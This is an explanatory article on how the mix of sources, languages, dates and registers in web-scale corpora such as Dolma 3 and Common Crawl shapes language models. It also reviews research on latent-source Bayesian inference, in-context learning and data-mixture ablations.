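# Heterogeneous training data: how the mix of media, languages, periods and purposes in web-scale corpora shapes AI models

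## What is in a web-scale corpus, and in what ways does it vary?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a passage. Developers train it on a corpus, a collection of documents that today runs to trillions of words and comes mostly from the public web. Hardly anyone wrote these documents for a machine to read. They include court judgments, fan fiction, shop listings, sermons, software manuals and political pamphlets, in many languages, written to inform, sell, amuse or mislead. Researchers call this variety the heterogeneity of the training data. They study it because one model learns from all of it, and because developers decide how much of each kind goes in when they choose what to collect and what to discard.

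### How a model learns from text

Training starts with a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The learning procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It repeats this over the whole corpus.

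The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a text of N tokens it is the average

loss = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each actual token xᵢ after reading the ones before it. A probability of one quarter costs 2 bits and a probability of 1 costs nothing, so lower is better. Perplexity restates the same quantity as 2 to the power of the loss: an average of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Bits per byte divides the total by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens, which lets researchers compare models whose tokenizers cut text differently.

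The pretraining loss has no term for truth, so it falls just as much when a model gets better at predicting horoscopes as when it gets better at predicting encyclopedia entries. A pretrained model will continue either kind of text. Later training stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant using examples of good answers and feedback on the model's own answers.

### From a web page to a training document

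OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other leading laboratories do not publish their mixtures, the proportions of different sources, languages and media in a corpus. Detailed knowledge comes from open projects, which release the data along with the model. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, gives a document count at almost every step of data preparation. Suppose a retired engineer put a page about repairing an old tractor on a personal website in 2009.

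The page first has to turn up in a crawl. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation, regularly runs a program that fetches web pages, and publishes the results. The crawl of April 2026 took two weeks and collected 2.19 billion pages from 43.2 million hosts. The crawler obeys robots.txt, a file that site owners can use to block crawlers, and it tries not to overload servers. Highly ranked sites therefore tend to have fewer pages in the archive than their rank would suggest, according to Common Crawl's statistics page on Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) adds that the published statistics describe the archive but do not model the population it samples.

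The crawler stores HTML, the code behind a web page, which is full of menus, footers and links. On the 1,111 annotated pages of *Babbar26 main x genre* (2026), the main content averaged 11,815 characters out of 58,951, about a fifth. Common Crawl offers a ready-made plain-text version, but the Olmo 3 team used text extracted from the raw files with an existing tool, Resiliparse. The team reused the output of an earlier open project, DCLM, for some of the crawls and ran the tool itself on the rest. Extraction removes pictures. It also damages mathematical notation, so the team took its mathematics pages from FineMath, a separate collection whose makers had reprocessed the pages to preserve the formulas.

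The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, which ran to the end of 2024. They used a blocklist of addresses to remove spam and adult sites, and simple rules to remove documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. They then used a language classifier to discard everything that was not English and applied a few rules about sentences, which left 38.8 billion documents.

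Exact duplicates made up 67% of the remaining pool, because crawlers return to the same sites and sites republish each other's text. Removing them left 12.8 billion documents. The team then removed near-copies, keeping only the most recently crawled document from each group, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, the team removed boilerplate that recurred across documents, which cut the volume of text by 14% and left 9.7 billion documents.

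Another classifier then gave each document a quality score. Its training examples of good text were collections of instructions and chatbot dialogues, together with ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its examples of bad text were ordinary filtered web text. The score therefore measures how closely a document resembles explanation and helpful conversation. A set of numbered repair instructions would probably outscore the engineer's reminiscences about the same tractor. Earlier audits have found that filters of this general sort also leave some groups of authors less represented in the corpus than others.

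In the last step, mixing, the team sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, making 480 bins. To find good proportions, it trained many very small models (30 million parameters, 3 billion tokens each), each on a different blend, and measured their bits per byte on a set of test tasks. It then fitted a regression to predict the scores of untried blends and picked the blend with the best predicted average. Within a topic, better pages could appear more than once, a form of upsampling (raising the share of one kind of document). In the paper's illustration, the worst 40% of pages are left out and the best 5% appear seven times.

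The final mixture drew on about 3.15 billion web documents, one in eighty of those at the start, and leaned heavily towards science and software. In trials on models with a billion parameters, it improved results on most of 54 tasks and made them slightly worse on 13. The tests mostly covered question answering, mathematics and code, so the share of politics in the corpus was determined by what suited those tests.

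### What the finished mixture contains

The web supplies about three quarters of the tokens in the resulting corpus, Dolma 3 Mix. The table gives the figures from *Olmo 3*.

| Kind of text | Tokens available | Tokens in the mixture | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
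| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Research papers with LaTeX formulas | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

Code enters at three times its natural volume and mathematics at more than four times. Wikipedia is a tiny fraction of the volume, although people often think of it as the main source of a model's knowledge. Its facts also reach the model through other pages that repeat them.

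Token counts depend on the tokenizer as well as the text. *SwaFlow* (2026), which trained a different family of models on the same mixture, counted 6.35 trillion tokens, compared with *Olmo 3*'s 5.93 trillion. Most of the gap comes from using a different tokenizer. *SwaFlow* also skipped the removal of repeated boilerplate, but that step affected less than 2% of the text.

The mixture also changes during training. After the main run on broad web text, the Olmo 3 team trained on another 100 billion tokens of narrower, more selective material, a stage called midtraining. Going by the labels in the paper's breakdown, about 57% of that material is synthetic, consisting of machine-written mathematics problems, code, questions and answers, and worked reasoning.

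Much published research still uses older corpora, which differ from today's. Google researchers made C4 in 2019 from a single month's crawl, and its English part has about 156 billion tokens. The Pile, released in 2020 by the volunteer group EleutherAI, combined 22 named sources, including books and medical papers. Both are now mainly of historical interest. The first Dolma, from 2024, reached three trillion tokens. For its Olmo 2 models, the institute behind Dolma took its web text from DCLM-Baseline, which keeps only the top tenth of an already filtered crawl (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Developers working in the open now mostly use Dolma 3, FineWeb for English and FineWeb2 for other languages. Where copyright is the main worry, they use Common Corpus, which has around two trillion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text.

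### Language

Language is the best-recorded difference between documents. Common Crawl runs a language detector on every HTML page and stores up to three languages for each; a label such as ["zho,eng"] marks a mainly Chinese page with some English. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.58% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, Turkish of 1.35%, Persian of 0.70% and Arabic of 0.65%. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in 30 languages, lists more languages from a crawl earlier that year: German 5.98%, Japanese 5.72%, Chinese 4.99%, Spanish 4.66%, French 4.61%, down to Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, at 0.0001% each.

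These shares do not follow the number of speakers. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two, using a slightly different crawl.

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% |
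| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% |

It is less clear how well the crawl matches the web itself. W3Techs, a survey that counts websites instead of pages, put English at 49.6% in July 2026. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which tries to estimate the whole web, puts English at only 20% and Chinese at 19%. If the second estimate is roughly right, Chinese has about a quarter of the share in Common Crawl that it has on the web. As Mortazavi and colleagues point out, none of these figures measures tokens. A language with long pages will take up more of a corpus than its page share suggests.

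Language labels can be unreliable for small languages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) processed 96 crawls into a corpus of 5 billion non-English documents, covering 1,868 combinations of language and script. When a small language resembles a much more common one, a small error rate on the common language's millions of pages can produce more mislabelled pages than there are genuine ones. In some cases, more than 90% of the documents labelled as one language were in another. To correct this, the team listed words common in each small language and rare elsewhere. For about a third of the languages, more than a tenth of the documents contained none of those words, and the team filtered these languages again. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a test set of web text in 109 languages, lets developers measure such mistakes on real pages.

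Most of the 1,868 combinations also contain little text, and only 203 have at least ten thousand documents. In 1,320 of the 1,868 (70%), more than half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. A model trained on a language only through such sites learns it as it is used in scripture and encyclopedia articles, not in jokes, arguments or recipes. Because language and kind of text vary together in such a corpus, a researcher who adds more of the language also adds more scripture.

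### Medium, culture and date

About 90% of Common Crawl's April 2026 crawl is HTML, according to Hugging Face. The rest includes tens of millions of PDFs and smaller numbers of files in many other formats. Developers who want more material that isn't HTML have to collect it themselves. The Allen Institute collected 238 million PDFs with its own crawler, and about 101 million remained after it removed duplicates, private information and unreadable files. For models that handle images and video, these usually come from separate collections that pair them with captions or transcripts.

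Web-scale corpora don't record the culture each page comes from. The nearest substitutes are the page's language and the last part of its web address, which may name a country, but both are misleading. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but accounts for 0.010% of the pages in Common Crawl. *M-GATE* attributes this to a Philippine internet that runs largely in English. Text by Filipinos is therefore mostly labelled "English", which doesn't distinguish it from text by Canadians. Similarly, the label "Persian" doesn't show whether an author is from Iran or Afghanistan, where people write closely related standard varieties of the language.

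The crawl's index records when each page was fetched, to the second, but none of the columns that Hugging Face lists gives the date of writing. The tractor page from 2009 would be dated 2026 if the crawler visited it in 2026, and so would an online edition of a Victorian novel. Removing duplicates can make this worse. The Olmo 3 team kept the latest copy in each group of duplicates, so old text that people keep reposting ends up with the date of its newest copy.

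The sources in a corpus can also end at different dates. In Dolma 3, the web pages and academic PDFs run to December 2024, the mathematics pages to September 2024, the LaTeX papers to April 2023 and Wikipedia to March 2023. A single knowledge cutoff of December 2024, the date after which the training data is meant to contain nothing, would be more than a year too late for Wikipedia. Recent crawls also differ from older ones in the kind of text they contain. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that AI-written and AI-edited text has been spreading, faster on English pages than on others.

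### Register, purpose and reliability

A register is a kind of text defined by its situation and purpose, such as news, opinion or instructions. Web pages are not labeled by register, but classifiers can estimate it. WebOrganizer, which sorted Dolma 3 into 24 topics, can also sort pages into formats such as tutorial, personal blog, user review or comment section. The Olmo 3 team used only the topics, so it chose how much of its corpus is about science but not the balance between textbooks and forum arguments within that science text.

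*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) examined storytelling in the original Dolma. It broke storytelling into features that theorists of narrative use, including conflict, anchoring in time and place, concreteness of language, and focalization, which is the degree to which a passage presents events through one character's eyes. The team annotated 400 short passages by hand, had a language model label 25,000 more, and used those labels to train small classifiers, which then scored about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents. The classifiers agreed with the human labels on the features of character and setting at 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Human annotators had agreed with each other at about 0.7.

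The sources differ as one would expect. Reddit and the old books of Project Gutenberg score high on focalization and conflict and low on anchoring in time, while Wikipedia scores low on the first two and high on the third. Pages about crime and law contain plenty of conflict but are rarely told from anyone's point of view.

The spread within each category is more surprising. Scores for documents from the same source vary on average 96% as much as scores across the whole corpus, measured by standard deviation. The figure is 92% for documents on the same topic and 89% for those in the same format. Software documentation is much more uniform, at 31%, but Reddit is more varied than the entire corpus, at 109%. A developer who adds Reddit to get more stories will therefore also get many other kinds of text. Johnson and colleagues infer that a mixture heavy on Reddit would teach a model a lot about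 people's inner lives and little about place, but they trained no model to test this prediction. Their sample is also almost all English, and it deliberately favours narrative passages, so it cannot be used to estimate how much of Dolma is narrative.

Purpose and reliability are the least well recorded features of web pages in these datasets. The files often keep a page's web address, from which someone with outside knowledge can learn a good deal. By matching addresses against a list of outlets, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, compared with 1.0% of the Russian ones. But no such list exists for most sites. The quality score is no substitute because it measures style, so a fluent, patient explanation of a false claim can score highly. In ordinary pretraining the model does not receive the address anyway, so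 it has only the wording to distinguish a doctor's page about vitamin doses from a supplement seller's page on the same subject.

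## How can one model learn from sources that contradict each other?

A doctor's page and a supplement seller's page may give opposite advice about vitamin doses, and a model that learns from both has to predict both. The wording of a page usually reveals a good deal about where it came from. A model can therefore predict the next token better, and so lower its loss, by using those clues to keep the sources apart instead of averaging their advice into a position that neither author holds.

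### The latent-source formula

Suppose that every document comes from one of several latent sources, meaning unstated kinds of author or publication. The best possible prediction of the next token is then

p(next | text) = Σₛ p(s | text) × p(next | text, s).

Here p(s | text) is the probability that source s produced the text so far, and p(next | text, s) is the probability that this source would continue with a given token. The formula multiplies the two for each source and adds up the products. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) labels the two parts "infer latent" and "condition on the latent".

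Bayes' rule gives p(s | text), the posterior probability that the text came from source s. It multiplies the source's share of the corpus (the prior) by the probability that the source would produce this text, then rescales the results to add up to 1 across all sources.

Suppose a hypothetical corpus is 90% encyclopedias and 10% posts from a forum of Moon-hoax believers. After the words "the Moon landings were", the next word is "faked" with probability 0.01 in the encyclopedias and 0.7 on the forum. If the phrase is equally common in both, so that it gives no clue to the source, the model's probability for "faked" is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.079, or about 8%.

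Now put an opening line in front, one that has probability 0.0001 in the encyclopedias and 0.01 on the forum. The encyclopedias' weight becomes 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 and the forum's becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The forum's posterior is 0.001 / 0.00109, about 92%, and the probability of "faked" rises to about 64%. The model's parameters have not changed at all. A less distinctive opening line has a much smaller effect:

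| Opening line | Posterior of the forum | Probability of "faked" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% |
| Twice as likely on the forum | 18% | 14% |
| 100 times as likely on the forum | 92% | 64% |

Even with no opening line, the model writes "faked" in about 8 passages out of 100 and something else in the rest, rather than writing that the landings were partly faked. Once written, the word becomes further evidence and raises the forum's posterior probability from 10% to 89%, so the passage will probably continue in the forum's manner. Different passages from the same model can therefore contradict each other while each stays internally consistent.

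The model's output also depends on how developers pick words from its probabilities. At a low "temperature", a setting that favours the most likely tokens, the model rarely produces minority continuations. *Transcendence* (2024) shows that low-temperature sampling from a model trained on data from many experts works like a majority vote among them. In the example, "faked" would appear nearly every time after the distinctive opening line. Without that line, it would almost never appear, provided some other word had a probability well above 8%.

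Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, prove that prediction of this kind gives the lowest possible expected loss, but note that the theorem does not show whether any particular network can represent or learn such a predictor. The formula holds for any division of the corpus, such as by website, author or mood, because it is only a rule for adding up probabilities. A model's predictions could fit it without the model representing sources internally, so only experiments can show whether trained models keep track of who is writing.

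### Language models as models of writers

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model, while predicting the next word, sometimes forms a partial, approximate representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text. That representation then affects what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what they write. Andreas does not attribute a consistent set of beliefs to the model itself. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what a model trained on authors who disagree believes until some context has narrowed down who the author might be.

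Andreas illustrated the idea with an "incoherent encyclopedia". A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, and another third believe a different set, B. The remaining third, the O-type authors, believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and lists ten statements. Andreas generated 10,000 articles without author labels and used them to train an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time.

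Of the articles the trained network produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type author, close to the original one-third shares. If the network had averaged its sources, it would have mixed A and B statements freely, and nearly all of its articles would have fitted only an O-type author.

Andreas then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input. The probe identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy from the network's state at the fifth token. Andreas also started the network from the average state that A-type articles had produced, and it wrote A-type text 89% of the time. So the network held information about the author, and that information affected its output.

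The evidence from real text is less clear-cut. Andreas cites a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Andreas acknowledges that such findings cover only narrow aspects of what an author thinks and wants.

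Chess offers a cleaner test, because a player's rating measures skill independently of the text. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network to predict the next character in the move records of 16 million online games by players of mixed ability. Although the records contained no ratings, a probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same probe on an untrained network.

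Karvonen then computed a "skill vector" by subtracting the network's average internal activity in weak players' games from its average in strong players' games. Adding this vector to the network's activity during games that began with 20 random moves raised its win rate against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. Subtracting the vector instead lowered the rate to 5.9%. In games from the normal starting position, adding the vector only raised the rate from 69.6% to 72.3%.

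Karvonen tentatively suggests that 20 random moves look like beginners' play, so the network predicts that bad moves will follow. If so, the network could play better from such positions than it usually did, but played badly because it was imitating players who seemed weak.

### In-context learning as inference

A similar idea may explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt without changes to its parameters. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability. Short biographies often go from name to nationality to occupation, and to predict them well, a model has to infer early that the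 text is a biography. Xie and colleagues propose that a list of examples triggers the same inference, even though no real biography looks like such a list.

They call the hidden source a concept, written θ, and model each concept as a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Let θ* be the concept that actually generated the examples. After n examples, the evidence multiplies the weight of any other concept, relative to θ*, by

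exp(n · rₙ(θ)),

where rₙ(θ) is the logarithm of the prompt's probability under θ divided by its probability under θ*, averaged over the examples. If this average settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. At −0.5 per example, for instance, ten examples cut it to less than 1% of its original value.

Each join between examples adds an error unrelated to the task, because a step such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is improbable in any biography. The proof therefore requires each example to provide more information about the concept than the joins take away, which is easier with longer examples. It also assumes that the model has matched its training distribution exactly and that the right concept occurs in the training data.

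To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built an artificial corpus of about 10 million tokens from five concepts. They trained both LSTMs and transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the corpus contained only one concept, and also when tokens followed one another at random, with every transition possible. In this setting, in-context learning depended on having several internally consistent sources to tell apart.

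A 16-layer transformer reached 85% accuracy and a 12-layer one 81%, although both predicted ordinary documents equally well, so the training distribution cannot be the whole explanation. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theoretical result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. In-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts missing from the corpus, whereas people routinely give large models tasks that are at least partly new.

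### How varied must the training tasks be?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues looked for the point at which a model stops relying on tasks it has seen and starts solving new ones. Each task in their experiment is a hidden list of eight numbers that determines how an input maps to an output, with some noise. The model sees up to 16 input–output pairs and predicts the next output. The team varied the number of different tasks in the training data while keeping the total number of training sequences fixed.

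They compared the model with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor uses only the tasks in the training data and weights each by how well it fits the examples, as in the latent-source formula. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical method, which allows for any list of eight numbers. With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the memorising predictor and did poorly on new tasks. The turning point lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More data per task pushed the model towards memorising below that point and towards ridge regression above it, where the model solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

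The title calls this behaviour "non-Bayesian" because the memorising predictor would have achieved a lower training loss. The model was less accurate than that predictor on the tasks in its corpus, but it could also handle other tasks. High variety therefore made it depart from the latent-source formula, at least if the sources are the ones it was trained on.

Other experiments have found similar transitions. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured variety by something other than the number of tasks and saw models move from a specialised solution to a general one. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition persists when the training tasks share structure instead of being drawn evenly from all directions.

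Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced what happens inside a two-layer transformer trained on sequences from different sources, each a Markov chain (a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one). With fewer than about 94 chains, the model learned to identify which chain had produced a sequence and recall that chain's stored probabilities. With more chains, it first learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, a method that also works for unfamiliar chains. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, longer training would eventually switch it to recall. Above that, it kept the general method, apparently because it lacked the capacity to store all the chains.

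The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns two competing circuits, one for recall and one that is general. A circuit is a group of components that carry out a computation together. Slowing the learning of the general circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain, much as a source label would, raised the threshold tenfold because it made recall easier to learn.

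A model can also combine memorising with generalising. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on three kinds of task and described their predictions as a weighted average of a memorising predictor and a generalising one. The weights depend on each predictor's complexity and how well it fits the data. The memorising predictor fits the training tasks better but becomes more complex with every task added. This account, with three fitted constants, predicted the models' output almost perfectly throughout training.

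The thresholds themselves do not carry over to web text. Gibson and colleagues' lower threshold and the turning point in the regression experiment already differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Raventós and colleagues also gave every task equal weight, while a web corpus has a few enormous sources and many tiny ones. A large model may well recall Wikipedia's conventions and use more general methods for an obscure blog, but these experiments did not test such a mixture.

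### Do trained models carry out this inference?

The clearest evidence comes from small networks for which researchers can calculate the correct posterior. In Gibson and colleagues' recall circuit, the network condenses the sequence so far into a "task vector", which represents the probability of each chain. A later layer combines this vector with the current symbol to predict the next one. When the team inserted the vector from a chain B sequence while the network was reading a chain A sequence, the network predicted according to chain B. This network handles the two parts of the latent-source formula in separate components.

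Agarwal and colleagues tested transformers on random one-to-one pairings of 20 symbols. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such pairings, too many to memorise. The transformers' uncertainty matched the correct value to within a few thousandths of a bit. Simpler networks of similar size, which lack the transformer's mechanism for comparing tokens with one another, had far larger errors.

Models find it harder to choose between kinds of source than to choose between sources of one kind. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, gave transformers number pairs that came either from a simple rule (add the same amount each time, starting again from 0 after 15) or from an arbitrary pairing of the 16 numbers. If the two are equally likely initially, one example leaves the odds even. A second example that fits the simple rule raises its probability to 94%, and a third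 to 99.5%. The transformer learned this inference fairly well when the symbols had fixed meanings. When the team relabelled the symbols in every sequence, the transformer failed, even with 112 times as many parameters. It could handle relabelling when the rule required only matching symbols and no arithmetic, so a model can use evidence about its source only if it can do the computation needed to extract that evidence.

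Shai and colleagues found that a transformer's internal activity encodes approximate probabilities for the hidden states of the process that generates its data, and *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) builds on that finding. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports a less complete representation of the posterior in 45 small models. The corresponding internal signal showed which of two values the evidence favoured, but did not vary with the amount of evidence. In the Moon example, such a signal would point to the forum after one suspicious line and be no stronger after five.

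For large language models the evidence is mixed. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, as they added examples of a persona's answers to its prompt. The model's tendency to answer like the persona rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. Bayes' rule predicts this kind of S-shaped curve, because each example multiplies the odds and a probability changes fastest when the odds are near even. Their formula, in which each additional example counts for less, predicted the model's behaviour in conditions not used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98.

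*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) fitted curves to real models and found that formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well, so a good fit does not establish that the models use Bayesian inference. Dalal and colleagues found that leading commercial models moved in the right direction on their tasks but were about 55 times less precise than small transformers trained for those tasks. However, they measured the commercial models only crudely.

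Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether models could revise probabilities correctly as evidence came in, using games of Twenty Questions and an invented world of protein experiments. The models generally violated Bayes' rule. Reasoning before answering and running code improved the results drastically, and some models then computed the correct posteriors exactly. The paper also cites earlier studies in which the order and position of evidence in a prompt changed its influence, which should not happen when the order carries no information. Its own tests required models to weigh hypotheses explicitly. A model that does this badly might still be good at recognizing a hoax forum page from its wording, so the results are stronger evidence against exact Bayesian updating than against sensitivity to sources.

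### Where the formula falls short

How a transformer selects the right rule for its context is still an open question, according to *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026). Gibson and colleagues traced one way this can happen in a two-layer network with ten symbols. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) reports that some of the internal patterns in Agarwal and colleagues' small transformers also appear in production-scale models. It does not claim that these models compute true posteriors for natural language, where nobody can work out the correct posteriors for comparison. The formula therefore describes ideal behaviour that large models partly match, and the mechanism behind their behaviour remains largely unknown.

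The formula also treats p(next | text, s) as if the model had a separate predictor for every source. A real model has one set of parameters, which all the sources share. Sharing is efficient because the encyclopedias and the hoax forum use the same grammar and mostly the same vocabulary. But capacity is limited, as the upper threshold in the Markov-chain experiment shows, and a model that cannot store every source separately has to approximate some of them. It is most likely to approximate small sources that resemble a much larger one, because treating them as part of the larger one raises the average loss only slightly.

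A model can separate sources only when the text contains a cue. In Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing marked which was which. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, models of four sizes gave the correct solution just under half of the probability, between 43.5% and 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59%, while the smaller ones showed no preference for it.

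Truth thus had at most a modest advantage over random error and usually none over an equally common, consistent falsehood. Web pages rarely lack cues so completely, but a short, neutrally worded question has almost none. It could open an encyclopedia entry, a forum thread or a sales page, so a pretrained model's answer will depend heavily on how often each kind of source appears in the corpus.

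## Does a variety of sources make a model more capable?

If a pretrained model's answers depend on how often each kind of source appears in its corpus, developers should be able to change its abilities by changing those proportions. Researchers test this by training several models that are identical except for their data. In these experiments, models trained on a broad mixture usually outperform models trained on a single kind of text. But the best corpora still exclude some text, which often improves the model.

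### Removing part of a corpus

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on altered versions of C4 and the Pile. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further on examples of a particular task) and compared the scores. Models of this size are small by today's standards, so the comparisons matter more than the exact figures.

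To measure each source's value, the team grouped the Pile's 22 sources into nine domains and trained nine models, each on all but one of the domains. It tested the models on 27 sets of questions. The table shows the percentage change in average score relative to a model trained on the whole Pile.

| Domain removed | Share of the Pile | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 |
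| Books | 7% | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb (pages that Reddit users linked to) | 7% | −1.4 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 15% | −1.2 |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 |
| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 |
| Social media | 1% | +0.4 |

Removing the books did far more harm than removing nearly three times as much code and mathematics, so volume alone does not explain this ranking. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books matter most because they cover so many topics. Removing the academic papers raised the model's score on academic questions by 2.2, while removing Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9. Specialised text was harder to replace in medicine. Removing PubMed lowered the score on biomedical questions by 5.8, more than removing Common Crawl did.

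The team concluded that the variety of sources matters more than their quality or size. The experiment supports this only in part. Removing Common Crawl reduces variety but also takes away more than a quarter of the text, so the effects of variety and quantity are hard to separate. The team lacked the resources to repeat its runs, and some results look like noise, such as a rise of 7.2 in the score on one group of questions when Wikipedia was removed. The large losses at the top of the table are therefore more reliable than the order of the rows below them. The questions required no programming, so the experiment did not test whether training on code improves that skill.

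Filtering experiments gave clearer evidence that the choice of text matters as well as the amount. Longpre and colleagues scored the pages in C4 by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, with a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM models. Removing the lowest-scoring 27% of the corpus raised the average by 1.2, while removing the highest-scoring 27% lowered it by 3.1.

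The mildest quality filter, which removed 9% of the text, worked best and raised the average score by 2.5. The strictest removed 54% and still left the model slightly better than no filter. The mildest filter raised scores on academic and biomedical questions by more than 6 but lowered scores on questions about books by 2.2, and the strictest lowered the book scores by 6.7. The classifier rates books highly and academic papers poorly, so its quality scores were a bad guide to which subjects would benefit from filtering.

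Filtering out toxic text had the opposite effect. The team used Perspective, a Google tool that rates text for insults, profanity and threats. Removing the most toxic 24% of C4 lowered the average by 2.0, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7. The filtered models wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it, which is one argument for keeping some toxic text in a corpus.

The last property the team tested was the corpus's age. They built four versions of C4 from pages crawled up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and tested models trained on each version on news, tweets and scientific papers sorted by year. Scores fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the corpus and the test. The drop was steeper when the test was newer than the corpus, but the 2022 model also did worse than earlier ones on material from the Obama years.

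Fine-tuning on examples from the right year did not remove this loss. A one-year mismatch in the fine-tuning examples caused a larger loss, 2.8 points. In models with 20 million parameters, the effect of the pretraining date almost disappeared (0.08 points a year). Longpre and colleagues suggest that such small models lack the capacity to pick up subtle features of a period.

### Which registers help?

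The Pile's domains describe where a text came from. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) instead sorted text by register, or type of text. They took English web pages that a classifier had labelled by register and trained a separate model on each one. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The registers included a hybrid, made up of pages labelled as both instructions and information. They tested the models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks covering science, general knowledge and common sense.

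| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions, hybrid, description and opinion | 47.5% |
| The same four plus narrative | 47.2% |
| FineWeb, a filtered web corpus | 46.6% |
| Instructions, hybrid and description | 46.6% |
| Hybrid of instructions and information | 46.5% |
| The first four plus narrative and forum discussion | 46.4% |
| Unselected web text | 45.7% |
| Description of a thing or person | 45.2% |
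| Opinion | 44.7% |
| How-to instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Information in general | 43.7% |
| Forum discussion | 43.1% |
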